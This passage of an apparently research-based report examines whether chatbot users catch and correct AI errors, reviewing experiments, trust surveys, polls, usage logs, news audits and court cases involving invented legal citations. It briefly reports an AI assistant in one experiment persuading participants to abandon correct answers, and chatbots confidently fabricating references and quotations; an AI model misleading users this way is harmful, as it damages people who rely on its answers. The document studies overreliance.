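Users can sometimes detect a wrong answer from its explanation. In Kim and colleagues' materials, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. In one, the chatbot answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Because 213 million is about half of 430 million, people could catch this error without knowing any geography, but most still accepted the answer. Overall, people accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory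 explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

### Sources and links

Links can take readers to information that neither they nor the chatbot supplied. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare answer cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67% to 73%. Sources therefore helped people who mostly didn't know the answers tell right ones from wrong ones. But when the answer also came with an explanation, which most chatbots give by default, people accepted 77% of the wrong ones, so much of the benefit disappeared.

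Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and people seldom do in everyday use either. When participants opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they ignored the sources, so most wrong answers went uncorrected either way. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Participants also took about twice as long on each question when they opened sources.

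Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help by making it easier to try to check an answer. Whether the check succeeds depends on the reader and the question. The traveller who bought unnecessary insurance could have checked whether she needed it on a government website in a minute. But a link to a medical study doesn't help much if the reader can't tell whether the chatbot has summarised it accurately, and no document can show whether a supplement cured her tiredness.

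The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make matters worse. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, and a fabricated reference could have the same effect on anyone who doesn't open it.

### Warnings and stated error rates

Companies can easily add a general warning to a chatbot, but Blanchard and colleagues find the evidence that such warnings work weak and mixed. In a randomised trial with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, an intervention that discredited AI as a source made people trust it less in general, but AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

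General scepticism may not help people catch errors, even when they have the means to. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency noticed 53% of a machine's failures, while others noticed 19%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a machine is working. The result was unexpected and comes from only one experiment, but it is evidence against the assumption that wary users are good monitors.

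Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other remedies. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, some of it bad. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer, another saw it with highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a third saw advice that left them to work out the answer it supported. A comparison group saw the plain advice.

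The remedies reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people ignore good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between the two, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. It may be hard to interpret, since uncertainty about which word to use doesn't always mean uncertainty about the fact. The indirect advice made people rely more on themselves but took significantly longer to read. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

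A general warning or a single error rate applies equally to every answer, so neither can help a user decide which answers to doubt. But a user who knows the error rate can judge whether checking is worth the effort. In the earlier worked example, checking was worthwhile only if more than 10% of answers were wrong, and the user stopped because she believed that about 3% were. She would have continued if she had known that the true rate was 15%.

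More detailed rates would help her decide which answers to check. A chatbot company could report, for example, that its answers on children's medicines are wrong far more often than its answers on side effects. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in three domains. In these experiments, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately. They consider this kind of information promising, though the evidence is limited. Someone must first test the system on questions like the user's, and the information can go out of date when the company changes the model.

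The tests must also reflect how people use the system. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 people used language models to work through ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no more often than a comparison group using their usual resources. Giving participants an error rate of 5%, based on how the models performed alone, would have badly misled them.

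### What Verification Learning Theory predicts

Even an accurate error rate may lose its effect over time. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, sets out a mathematical model of how a stated rate affects checking and what people learn from it. He tested its consequences in simulations but has no data on real people. In the model, someone practises judging claims with an AI assistant, and after each claim she reads a correct explanation from another source. Her belief about the assistant combines what she has heard with what she has seen:

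Perceived reliability = (w × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (w + verdicts seen)

The weight w is the number of observed verdicts that would influence her as much as the statement does. If she hears that the assistant errs 20% of the time and gives this a weight of 10, she starts out thinking it is 80% reliable. After 40 verdicts that all prove right, she thinks it is 96% reliable. She is less likely to check the evidence when the assistant seems more reliable, so she checks less often as the correct verdicts add up.

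Trattner simulated a trustworthy assistant and varied what users heard about its reliability. Simulated users who heard that it was always right checked 16% of claims, while those who heard that it sometimes erred checked 40%. When it did err at the stated rate, they checked 57%. Three months later, users who had heard a false error rate were 2.4 percentage points better at judging new claims on their own, in a typical run, than those who had heard that the assistant was always right. Users who had seen real errors gained 3.6 points, and those whose task forced them to check gained 5.8.

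The directions of these effects follow from the model's assumptions, but their sizes depend on values that Trattner had to choose. He considers the benefit of a stated rate his riskiest prediction about who will do better, because in an earlier experiment with automated aids, warnings protected people less than experiencing a failure did. He expects a general notice that an assistant can make mistakes to have only a small effect, which would fade as users saw the assistant give right answers. The trial of the ChatGPT warning agrees with this expectation, although it did not test the model.

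Trattner explicitly excludes practice without correct feedback, because people then can't learn whether a verdict was right. He also excludes everyday use in which errors go unnoticed. The model therefore doesn't cover the traveller with the insurance policy, but its formula for belief can illustrate the risk. Suppose a chatbot errs 20% of the time, and a user is told this and gives that figure the weight of 10 answers. She then asks 100 questions, notices a quarter of the 20 errors and counts everything else as right. By the formula, she now thinks the chatbot is 94% reliable. Her experience has undone most of the effect of the accurate figure, so the company would have to keep repeating it.

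### Answering before seeing the chatbot's answer

A user who answers a question before seeing the chatbot's answer can treat disagreement as a sign of a possible error. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which answering first reduced overreliance. Bo and colleagues had all their participants answer first to engage them in the task, so their results can't show how much difference it made.

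A user's disagreement with a chatbot helps identify the chatbot's errors only if the user knows something about the subject. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they would disagree on about 340, with the chatbot right on 270 and the user right on 70. By checking those 340 answers, the user would find 70 of the chatbot's 100 errors, about twice as many as by checking 340 answers at random.

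If she can't check, she should usually still go with the chatbot when they disagree, because it is right in 79% of those cases. She would avoid 70 errors by sticking to her own answers, but lose 270 right answers. A user who is only guessing learns nothing from disagreement, since the chatbot is right 90% of the time whether or not she agrees with it.

The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments all answered first, but the assistant still persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers they were sure of. Answering first also takes time, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't want to work out the answer themselves.

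### Practice with feedback

Jones and colleagues found that feedback giving people the right answers made them much less willing to follow a bad adviser. But learning that an adviser is usually wrong, or usually right, helps people calibrate their overall trust more than it helps them discriminate between right and wrong answers. To identify individual errors, people need to learn what errors look like.

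Trattner's model concerns this second kind of learning. In one of his examples, an assistant assesses the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only trial tested the drink on trained athletes. Someone who learns to check whether a study's participants match the people a claim is about could do the same with a claim about a reading app, or with a chatbot's summary of a study if they opened the study. The model leaves out how people recognise which check an unfamiliar claim needs, which is a large part of the difficulty in everyday use.

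How much people learn also depends on how they receive feedback. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina on judging the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation shown after their own answer. When they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation with its explanation, they learned no more than from hearing whether they were right. Marked quiz questions may therefore teach people more about a chatbot's errors than the same number of ordinary conversations.

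Practice with AI may even weaken people's own judgement. Trattner cites a four-week study in which people judged claims better while talking with an AI, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the course of the study. The study had no comparison group, so something else, such as fatigue or harder claims, may have caused the decline.

Few users will ever receive regular feedback from an independent source. An employer could provide it by having staff judge old chatbot answers and then showing them an expert's marks. Nobody can give such feedback on questions where even experts can't tell whether the advice was right.

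### The cost of rejecting right answers

Trattner cites a recent experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people's accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when an AI advised them correctly and fell by about 15 when it advised them wrongly. At those rates, the advice helps on average if it is right more than three-eighths of the time. A remedy that makes people ignore a fairly accurate chatbot could therefore easily do more harm than the errors it prevents.

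The experiments tend to hide this drawback because they use so many wrong answers. Half of the answers were wrong in both Palod and colleagues' experiment and Kim and colleagues'. This makes errors easier to study, but it also means that rejecting an answer is the right choice half the time.

Suppose instead that a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and that people who read arguments for and against its answers accept right and wrong ones at the same rates as Palod and colleagues' participants did. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject 53 of the 100 wrong ones and 291 of the 900 right ones, or more than five right answers for each wrong one. If they can't check the answers themselves, they would do better to accept everything unless acting on a wrong answer does at least five and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If it does more than 13 times as much harm, they would do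 better still to reject everything.

People would probably reject fewer answers if they knew that most were right, so rejections may do less harm in practice. Rejecting an answer also does less harm when the user can get help elsewhere. Someone with a pharmacist nearby who wrongly rejects an answer about a medicine may only have to make a phone call.

General caution does harm even when people have the evidence in front of them. Trattner simulated people who became more reluctant to accept claims without learning anything about how to judge them. Their accuracy fell by 9.8 percentage points on claims they should have accepted. It rose by 4.3 points on claims they should have rejected, and by the same amount on claims the evidence could not settle. Counting only the false claims people rejected would have made this look like an improvement.

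## Surveys of chatbot acceptance, trust and use

Unlike experimenters, survey researchers reach people who use chatbots in everyday life, but they usually don't know whether the chatbots' answers were right.

### What the pooled studies found

Researchers have applied acceptance models to AI tools in hundreds of surveys at universities alone. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) combines results from studies that appeared in 2026. Of 151 records, 119 met its criteria, and each pooled estimate is based on 11 to 20 studies.

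Perceived usefulness predicted intention to use the tools with a weight of 0.33. If one student rated a tool one standard deviation more useful than another student with the same other beliefs did, her intention to use it was typically a third of a standard deviation stronger. The weight was 0.21 for ease of use, 0.21 for social influence and 0.58 for general attitude. Intention predicted use with a weight of 0.52.

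These averages agree with TAM, but the individual studies differed widely. For four of the six pooled relationships, the range of effects to expect in a new setting included zero. Usefulness also mattered less in Chinese samples (0.27) than elsewhere (0.37). A university therefore could not rely on the pooled weight alone to predict how far use would fall if students came to think less of a chatbot.

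Two other meta-analyses differ on whether trust comes before or after usefulness. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 40 studies and concluded that usefulness affects intention through trust and attitudes. Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption*, combined 30 studies with over 14,000 respondents in 16 countries. In their model, a tool's credibility makes it seem more useful, as trust did in Gefen and colleagues' study of online shops.

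Whether trust or perceived usefulness comes first matters for self-correction. If people trust a chatbot because they find it useful, someone who catches an error may keep trusting it because it still saves her an hour a day. If they find it useful because they trust it, the same error should reduce both trust and perceived usefulness. Survey answers collected at one time can fit either explanation, so pooling more of them doesn't show which is right.

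### Asking ChatGPT about health

*What factors predict user acceptance of ChatGPT for mental and physical healthcare* (Kelly, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 216 Australians who had used ChatGPT at least once. Most were young women, and many were psychology students. They read about situations such as a knee injury or feeling down, then rated their agreement with statements about using ChatGPT for advice, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

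For physical health, trust predicted intention slightly better than usefulness did (weights of 0.32 and 0.29), but usefulness was the stronger predictor for mental health (0.42, against 0.24 for trust). Together with ease of use, privacy concerns, age and gender, these two beliefs accounted for 43% to 44% of the variation in intentions.

Usefulness and trust overlapped a good deal, which is one reason to be careful with any single weight. Usefulness had a weight of 0.47 in the physical health model before the researchers added trust and privacy concerns, but part of that weight reflected the overlap with trust.

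Kelly and colleagues measured trust by asking respondents whether ChatGPT would be dependable, reliable, honest and trustworthy, whether it would provide a favourable service, and whether it would "care about me". None of these questions was about whether ChatGPT had given the respondent a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues cite tests of ChatGPT's accuracy, including one in which it answered 71% of cardiology cases consistently and correctly, but they did not test the advice their own respondents had received or compare anyone's trust with a measure of accuracy.

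On average, respondents trusted ChatGPT less for mental health (3.6 out of 7) than for physical health (3.8). They may have been responding sensibly to a difference in reliability, or they may have felt that a machine shouldn't deal with people's low moods. The survey can't show which explanation is right without a measure of accuracy for both kinds of advice.

The survey also measured intention, which may not match behaviour because people seldom know in advance when they will need health advice. Respondents said whether they planned to ask ChatGPT for health advice in the next two weeks, whether they would recommend it and whether their interest would grow. Nobody checked two weeks later whether they had used it, and only 23 of the 216 had used it for health information in the two weeks before the survey.

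Kelly and colleagues advise companies to encourage use by promoting how useful their products are, and to build trust by rigorously testing them to reduce misinformation. In their model, either step could raise predicted use.

### Light and heavy users

If experience corrects people's beliefs, heavy users should think differently from light ones. In *Trust, Usefulness, and Satisfaction in ChatGPT Adoption*, Lee, Lai and colleagues looked for such differences among 359 Vietnamese students in spring 2025. All the students had used ChatGPT for at least a month, and the researchers separated light from heavy users at two hours a week.

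| | Lighter users | Heavier users |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 5.16 |
| Average rating of information quality | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Average intention to continue | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Weight of information quality on trust | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Weight of satisfaction on intention to continue | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that information quality affected heavier users' trust less than half as strongly as lighter users' (0.14 against 0.29). They suggest that the heavier users had met so many invented references and other errors that good-looking information no longer persuaded them. This would be a form of learning, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two groups' coefficients is not statistically significant (p = 0.16), nor is the difference in their quality ratings, and the questionnaire did not ask whether students had found any errors.

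If the difference is real, it may make self-correction less likely. By these weights, a fall of one standard deviation in a student's opinion of ChatGPT's information would lower her trust by 0.29 standard deviations if she were a lighter user, but by only 0.14 if she were a heavier one. Heavier users would have more chances to notice a decline in quality, but their trust would respond less to it.

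The weaker link between satisfaction and intention to continue is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it was one of seven comparisons and could well be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that heavier users may continue out of habit or for lack of alternatives. If so, they would be less likely to stop when disappointed.

Some of the measures also don't match their labels. The four statements meant to measure usefulness are about whether ChatGPT is easy to learn, easy to become skilful with, and easy to use for finding and choosing products. "Accountability" was meant to capture whether ChatGPT seems answerable for its output, but the statements are about whether students feel responsible for checking that output. Hours per week are a poor measure of experience, since a student who started using ChatGPT last month may use it every evening.

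### Users who distrust the references

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh how much they trusted ChatGPT overall and for eleven kinds of task. The students trusted it least for finding sources (2.2 out of 5), yet of all the task ratings, this one had the strongest correlation with overall trust (0.31). Bouyzourn and Birch call this paradoxical and interpret it as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine that seems competent.

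Students who trusted the references least also tended to trust ChatGPT least overall. A simpler explanation for this correlation is that some of them had caught ChatGPT inventing references and had lowered their opinion of it. A reference is easy to check, because the article either exists or doesn't. One of the four students whom the researchers interviewed said he began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but stopped trusting it for complex questions after he looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

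These figures give little support to either explanation. The correlation for sources was only slightly higher than those for problem-solving (0.24) and gathering information (0.23), and with 115 students such gaps could easily be due to chance. Overall trust correlated much more strongly with students' belief in ChatGPT's expertise (0.55) than with any task.

Students trusted ChatGPT most for summarising, with an average of 3.1, closely followed by explaining and coding. Bouyzourn and Birch describe summaries and code as easy to verify. This is true of much code, and another interviewee said he trusted ChatGPT for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Summaries are much harder to check. Students' trust in summaries had almost no correlation with their overall trust (−0.04).

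People who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than others (3.4 versus 2.9). Those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than those who didn't or weren't sure (3.1 versus 3.4). Bouyzourn and Birch say that use may build trust or trust may encourage use. Like the other two studies, theirs did not measure how accurate ChatGPT's answers were.

### Why one questionnaire can't show correction

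All three studies asked each participant about both beliefs and their supposed effects in one sitting. This can produce common-method bias, in which answers correlate partly because of how the researchers collected them. Some people agree with most statements. Others feel they ought to say they will use ChatGPT because they have just called it reliable. Someone in a good mood may rate everything higher.

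A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that such habits account for a share m of the variation in each of two scores and have nothing to do with the beliefs themselves. Then:

Observed correlation = m + (1 − m) × correlation between the beliefs

In Kelly and colleagues' questions about physical health, trust and intention had a correlation of 0.58. The correlation between the beliefs themselves would be 0.47 if m were 20%, and about 0.30 if m were 40%. Nobody knows the right value of m for this survey, and random errors in the answers would have the opposite effect, lowering the observed correlation.

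A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't fully explain the results, because respondents who agreed more with statements about privacy risks had weaker intentions to use ChatGPT. But a general liking for ChatGPT could raise respondents' ratings of trust, usefulness and intention together while lowering their worries about privacy, even if they had no separate opinion on any of them.

Lee and colleagues checked for the bias with Harman's test, which measures how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying factor could explain. The result was 47%, below the usual limit of 50%, so they concluded that there was no problem. This is not very reassuring, because one factor still accounted for almost half of the variation in answers about eight supposedly different things, and the test can't distinguish a shared habit of answering from a real connection between the beliefs.

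Even if everyone answered accurately, a single survey of current users would not show whether people correct themselves over time. Suppose that 1,000 people start using a chatbot and all rate their trust at 4 out of 5. Later, 400 of them notice serious errors and lower their trust to 2, and 300 of those stop using it. A survey of the remaining 700 users would find 600 people at 4 and 100 at 2, for an average of 3.7. It would miss most of the people who changed their minds, and it would give the same result if 600 trusting and 100 wary people had started using the chatbot and none had learned anything since.

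The same problem affects comparisons between light and heavy users. If people who catch errors start using the chatbot less, they move into the light group, and those who still trust it remain in the heavy group. A survey could then find that heavy users trust the chatbot more, even though experience had made many users trust it less.

To observe correction, researchers would need to survey the same people several times, including those who stop using the chatbot, and record their use instead of asking about it. They would also need to know how often the chatbot was wrong on the kinds of questions those people ask. Otherwise they could not tell whether a fall in trust was a correction or a mistake.

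### Polls of the public

Opinion polls also include non-users, and some repeat their questions over time. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026. In it, 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever.

A year earlier, the first figure was 22%. The change is far smaller than the margin of error (3.3 percentage points), and Quinnipiac University describes trust as largely unchanged. The Decoder's headline, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, is therefore misleading, and the article itself describes the figures as virtually the same. People's view of AI's effects did clearly worsen, with the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rising from 44% to 55%.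 But someone who fears losing her job to AI can still believe what a chatbot tells her about vaccines.

Use increased over the same year. In Quinnipiac University's (2026) trend figures, the share of adults who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. This comparison is rough because people had to volunteer that they never used AI, the pollsters had changed the list of activities they read out, and the share who gave no answer fell from 11% to 4%. The rise in using AI to research topics of interest, from 37% to 51%, is better evidence because that activity was on both lists.

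A newer poll found slightly more confidence in information from AI than in 2024. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 American adults in July and August 2026. About half (49%) were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable. Opinions of AI's effect on society again moved the other way, with 52% thinking it would do more to hurt than to help, up from 44% in 2025.

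The same poll found that daily use of chatbots had risen from 6% to 11% since 2024. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the question concerned getting information about the government, so the figure is weak evidence about other uses, such as recipes or homework. Chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources for government information, with only 7% of people trusting them a great deal or quite a bit.

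These national figures mix users with people who have never tried a chatbot. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) separates them, using a poll from November 2025. Of people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust in its information. The share was 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among people who never used it. Based on NORC's figures for the size of each group, about two thirds of users had at least some trust, compared with half of all adults.

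The polls also worded their questions differently. Half of adults in NORC's poll had "some trust", which is a much lower bar than trusting AI most of the time, as 21% did in Quinnipiac University's poll. Only 5% in NORC's poll had a lot of trust.

Flat national trust could hide a change among users. In NORC's poll, trust was 20% among people who never use AI and 56% among those who use it occasionally. Even if starting to use AI occasionally raised people's trust by that full gap, a six-point fall in the share of non-users would raise national trust by only about two points, which polls of this size can't reliably detect. The polls also can't rule out that experienced users lost a little trust while new users gained some. And since AI models improved during the year, even truly constant trust could mean that people were slow to notice the improvement.

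### When people say they check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people directly about errors in an online survey in December 2024 and January 2025. Most respondents were in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

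Those who checked selectively often considered how much a mistake would matter. They checked material for university or work but not simple facts. This roughly matches the recommendation in the worked example of the decision to check, as long as users have a fair idea of how often the chatbot is wrong. One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct, even though the stakes don't change how often a chatbot is right.

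Other participants checked answers only when something looked wrong. "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", said one. Ryser and colleagues recommend this kind of intuition as a quick filter but warn that it can mislead. It is a seriously flawed way to learn how reliable a chatbot is, because it catches clumsy errors but misses plausible ones.

Of the participants, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, which are false but plausible outputs, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One participant wrote that they hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule it out. People who haven't noticed a hallucination can't be sure they haven't encountered one.

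When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a significant one. The 49% probably includes many people who had never noticed an error, so it doesn't show that errors leave half of users' trust unchanged. If these percentages all describe the same people, anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three quarters of those who had encountered hallucinations could have kept their trust.

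Some participants lost trust while filling in the questionnaire because it included an example of a hallucination. One was alarmed "because I had a lot of texts summarized" and wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether. Everyday use had evidently not warned this person, so the change counts as correction from outside under the definition used here.

Lower trust did not always change what people did. One participant became a bit suspicious of ChatGPT but did not use it less, and only two said they had cut back to using it as a supporting tool. Others became more careful or returned to ordinary web searches. Some contradicted themselves, saying both that they always verified the output and that they relied uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries.

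Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through a university's channels, LinkedIn and emails, so their sample was probably more careful than most users. They cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. The two surveys' results may be more similar than they seem, because 62% of Ryser and colleagues' sample checked selectively or never, and all of these people presumably accepted some answers without checking them.

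### Why people use what they say they don't trust

In NORC's figures, daily users were four times as likely as non-users to trust AI's information at least somewhat. This counts against concluding from the polls that trust matters less than acceptance models claim. Trust seems to have a lot to do with who uses AI, whichever causes the other, but it may have less to do with why total use grows. In the models, a tool can gain users by becoming more useful or easier to reach from a phone, even if trust doesn't change.

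People also use sources other than chatbots heavily while trusting them little. In AP-NORC's poll, 42% of adults got information about the government from social media every day, while only 12% trusted it a great deal or quite a bit. People evidently look at many sources that they wouldn't rely on for anything important.

People use chatbots mainly where mistakes do little harm, which better explains part of the pattern. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, compared with 20% for medical advice and 15% for personal advice. Ryser and colleagues' participants mostly used it to find ideas, improve their writing and explore new topics. People who trust AI "only some of the time" and use it for such things don't need to correct how they use it.

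But a fifth of adults is many people to have asked a chatbot for medical advice. Users also have to decide which mistakes would do little harm before they know what the mistakes are.

Some people probably rely on chatbots more than their answers to pollsters suggest. People tend to answer a question like "How much of the time can you trust AI?" with a general opinion, and caution is the respectable answer. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments said they would be unlikely to follow a bad assistant's advice in real life, though many had just followed it. The participants who claimed to verify everything except the summaries may also have overstated their caution. Surveys can't show how common this is, because people who overstate their caution to a pollster will also overstate their checking.

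Compulsion is a weaker explanation for the rise in AI use. Employers and universities do push people towards AI, and the share of adults who used it daily at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC. But personal use, which is generally voluntary, also grew. Over the same months, daily personal use rose from 15% to 21%, and the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%.

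Low-stakes mistakes and overstated caution have opposite implications for self-correction, but both could apply to the same person. She might be right to use a chatbot freely for gift ideas but wrong to think she treats its tax advice as suspiciously as she says. Pollsters could measure her behaviour more accurately by asking about the last answer she acted on and whether she checked it, though they would still be relying on her memory.

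## Records of real use: checking habits, audits and legal cases

Browsing records and chat logs are better evidence of checking than self-reports, because opening a source or challenging an answer usually leaves a trace.

### Opening a source, questioning an answer

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) has the best browsing records. In March 2025, 900 American adults let the centre record their web browsing. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary above the ordinary results.

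When a page had a summary, people opened a source cited in the summary on just 1% of visits, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. On another 8% of these visits, people clicked an ordinary search result, which can also serve as a check, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

People may have checked some of the other 99% of summaries. The centre looked only at the next page each person visited, so it didn't count a second search to confirm the first as opening a source. The researchers also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, and some people may originally have seen different ones. Many searches don't need checking anyway. The comparison with ordinary pages is rough too, because Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words, and someone who types the name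 of a shop generally wants its website.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for signs within conversations that users were checking its answers. It used Claude to classify 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026.

| Share of conversations in which the user | All | Claude produced a document, program or similar | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
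| Checked facts that mattered | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Identified context Claude might lack | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

When Claude produced a finished piece of work, users gave it more detailed instructions but challenged it less. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished. But the chat doesn't show when a programmer runs Claude's code and finds that it works, so the middle column probably understates checking more than the others do.

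The sample may also make users look more careful than they are, because it leaves out chats with a single question and answer. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in only 3.2% of the conversations where they didn't refine its first response. None of these figures measures how often users detect errors. Anthropic did not establish which answers were wrong, so a user who questioned Claude's reasoning may have been objecting to a correct answer.

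For a second report, in September 2026, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask 129 people on its courses how they check Claude's work. About half described comparing it with something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or a colleague's opinion. Among the 62 who named an obstacle to checking, the most common was their lack of expertise in the subject. The researchers had expected people to complain about lack of time.

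Eighteen of the accounts were about an error that the person had missed and later discovered. Half of these people said the error had changed how they work, which is self-correction. For example, some now make Claude quote its source before it gives a recommendation. However, most of the people interviewed were keen daily users, and they could only describe errors they had eventually learned about.

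### What auditors found in news answers

People who ask a chatbot about the news often don't know what has happened, so they can't easily judge the answer. Journalists can judge it better. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

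According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The share that were factually wrong is lower, because the 45% includes answers with serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, which affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, which is the figure closest to an error rate. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, but EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing.

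An auditor can see errors that readers miss, but only in the sample of answers the auditor tests. A reader can't learn from the audit results, or from a general warning, which of her own answers were wrong.

The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU cautions that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Excessive trust in an assistant can become justified just because the tool improves, as can the METR developers' belief that AI saved them time. The trust would be excessive again if the assistant got worse.

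Chatbots have not improved steadily in every subject. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to each of eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 court cases the models cited. Early versions of GPT-4o invented far fewer cases than GPT-3.5 had, but the rate rose again with the later GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its citations. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so the test can't show how today's models would do.

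Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that legal research systems that look up documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and anyone with a legal database can check whether those decisions exist. If a lawyer doesn't notice that a chatbot invented one, the opposing lawyer or the judge may. Court filings therefore show what happens when someone other than the user has the means and a motive to check.

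The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York judge penalised two lawyers over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases. The collection includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged.

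His database held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Some of this growth reflects the additional time he has had to find cases.

Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found 885 American cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a barrister's collection of confirmed and suspected British incidents. It provisionally attributes 64% to people who represented themselves and 18% to lawyers.

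Still, senior professionals make the same mistake. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that an English crown prosecutor had cited a case that doesn't exist, and the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to a web search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). Clicking on a source might have prevented the error.

### One brief, from filing to fine

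Chief Judge Elrod (2026) describes one such case in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. A trial court had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for suing two companies without properly investigating his client's claims. They appealed, and another lawyer at the firm filed a reply brief.

Three months later, on 18 December 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ordered her to explain 16 apparently fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief. One misstatement was that an earlier court had reversed a penalty that it had actually upheld. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases and sounded like something a judge might have written.

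The lawyer replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the case summaries on the legal websites she named and could not find the false quotations. When they asked her directly, she admitted to using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. They didn't believe her, and on 18 February 2026 they fined her $2,500. They wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

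She told the court that she first learned of the errors from its order, and the judges saw no reason to doubt this. Her side had won the appeal in January 2026, when the same judges cancelled the $33,000 penalty, so the outcome would not have alerted her. If nobody had looked up the quotations, she could reasonably have remembered the brief as a success.

### Which errors an opponent or a judge can see

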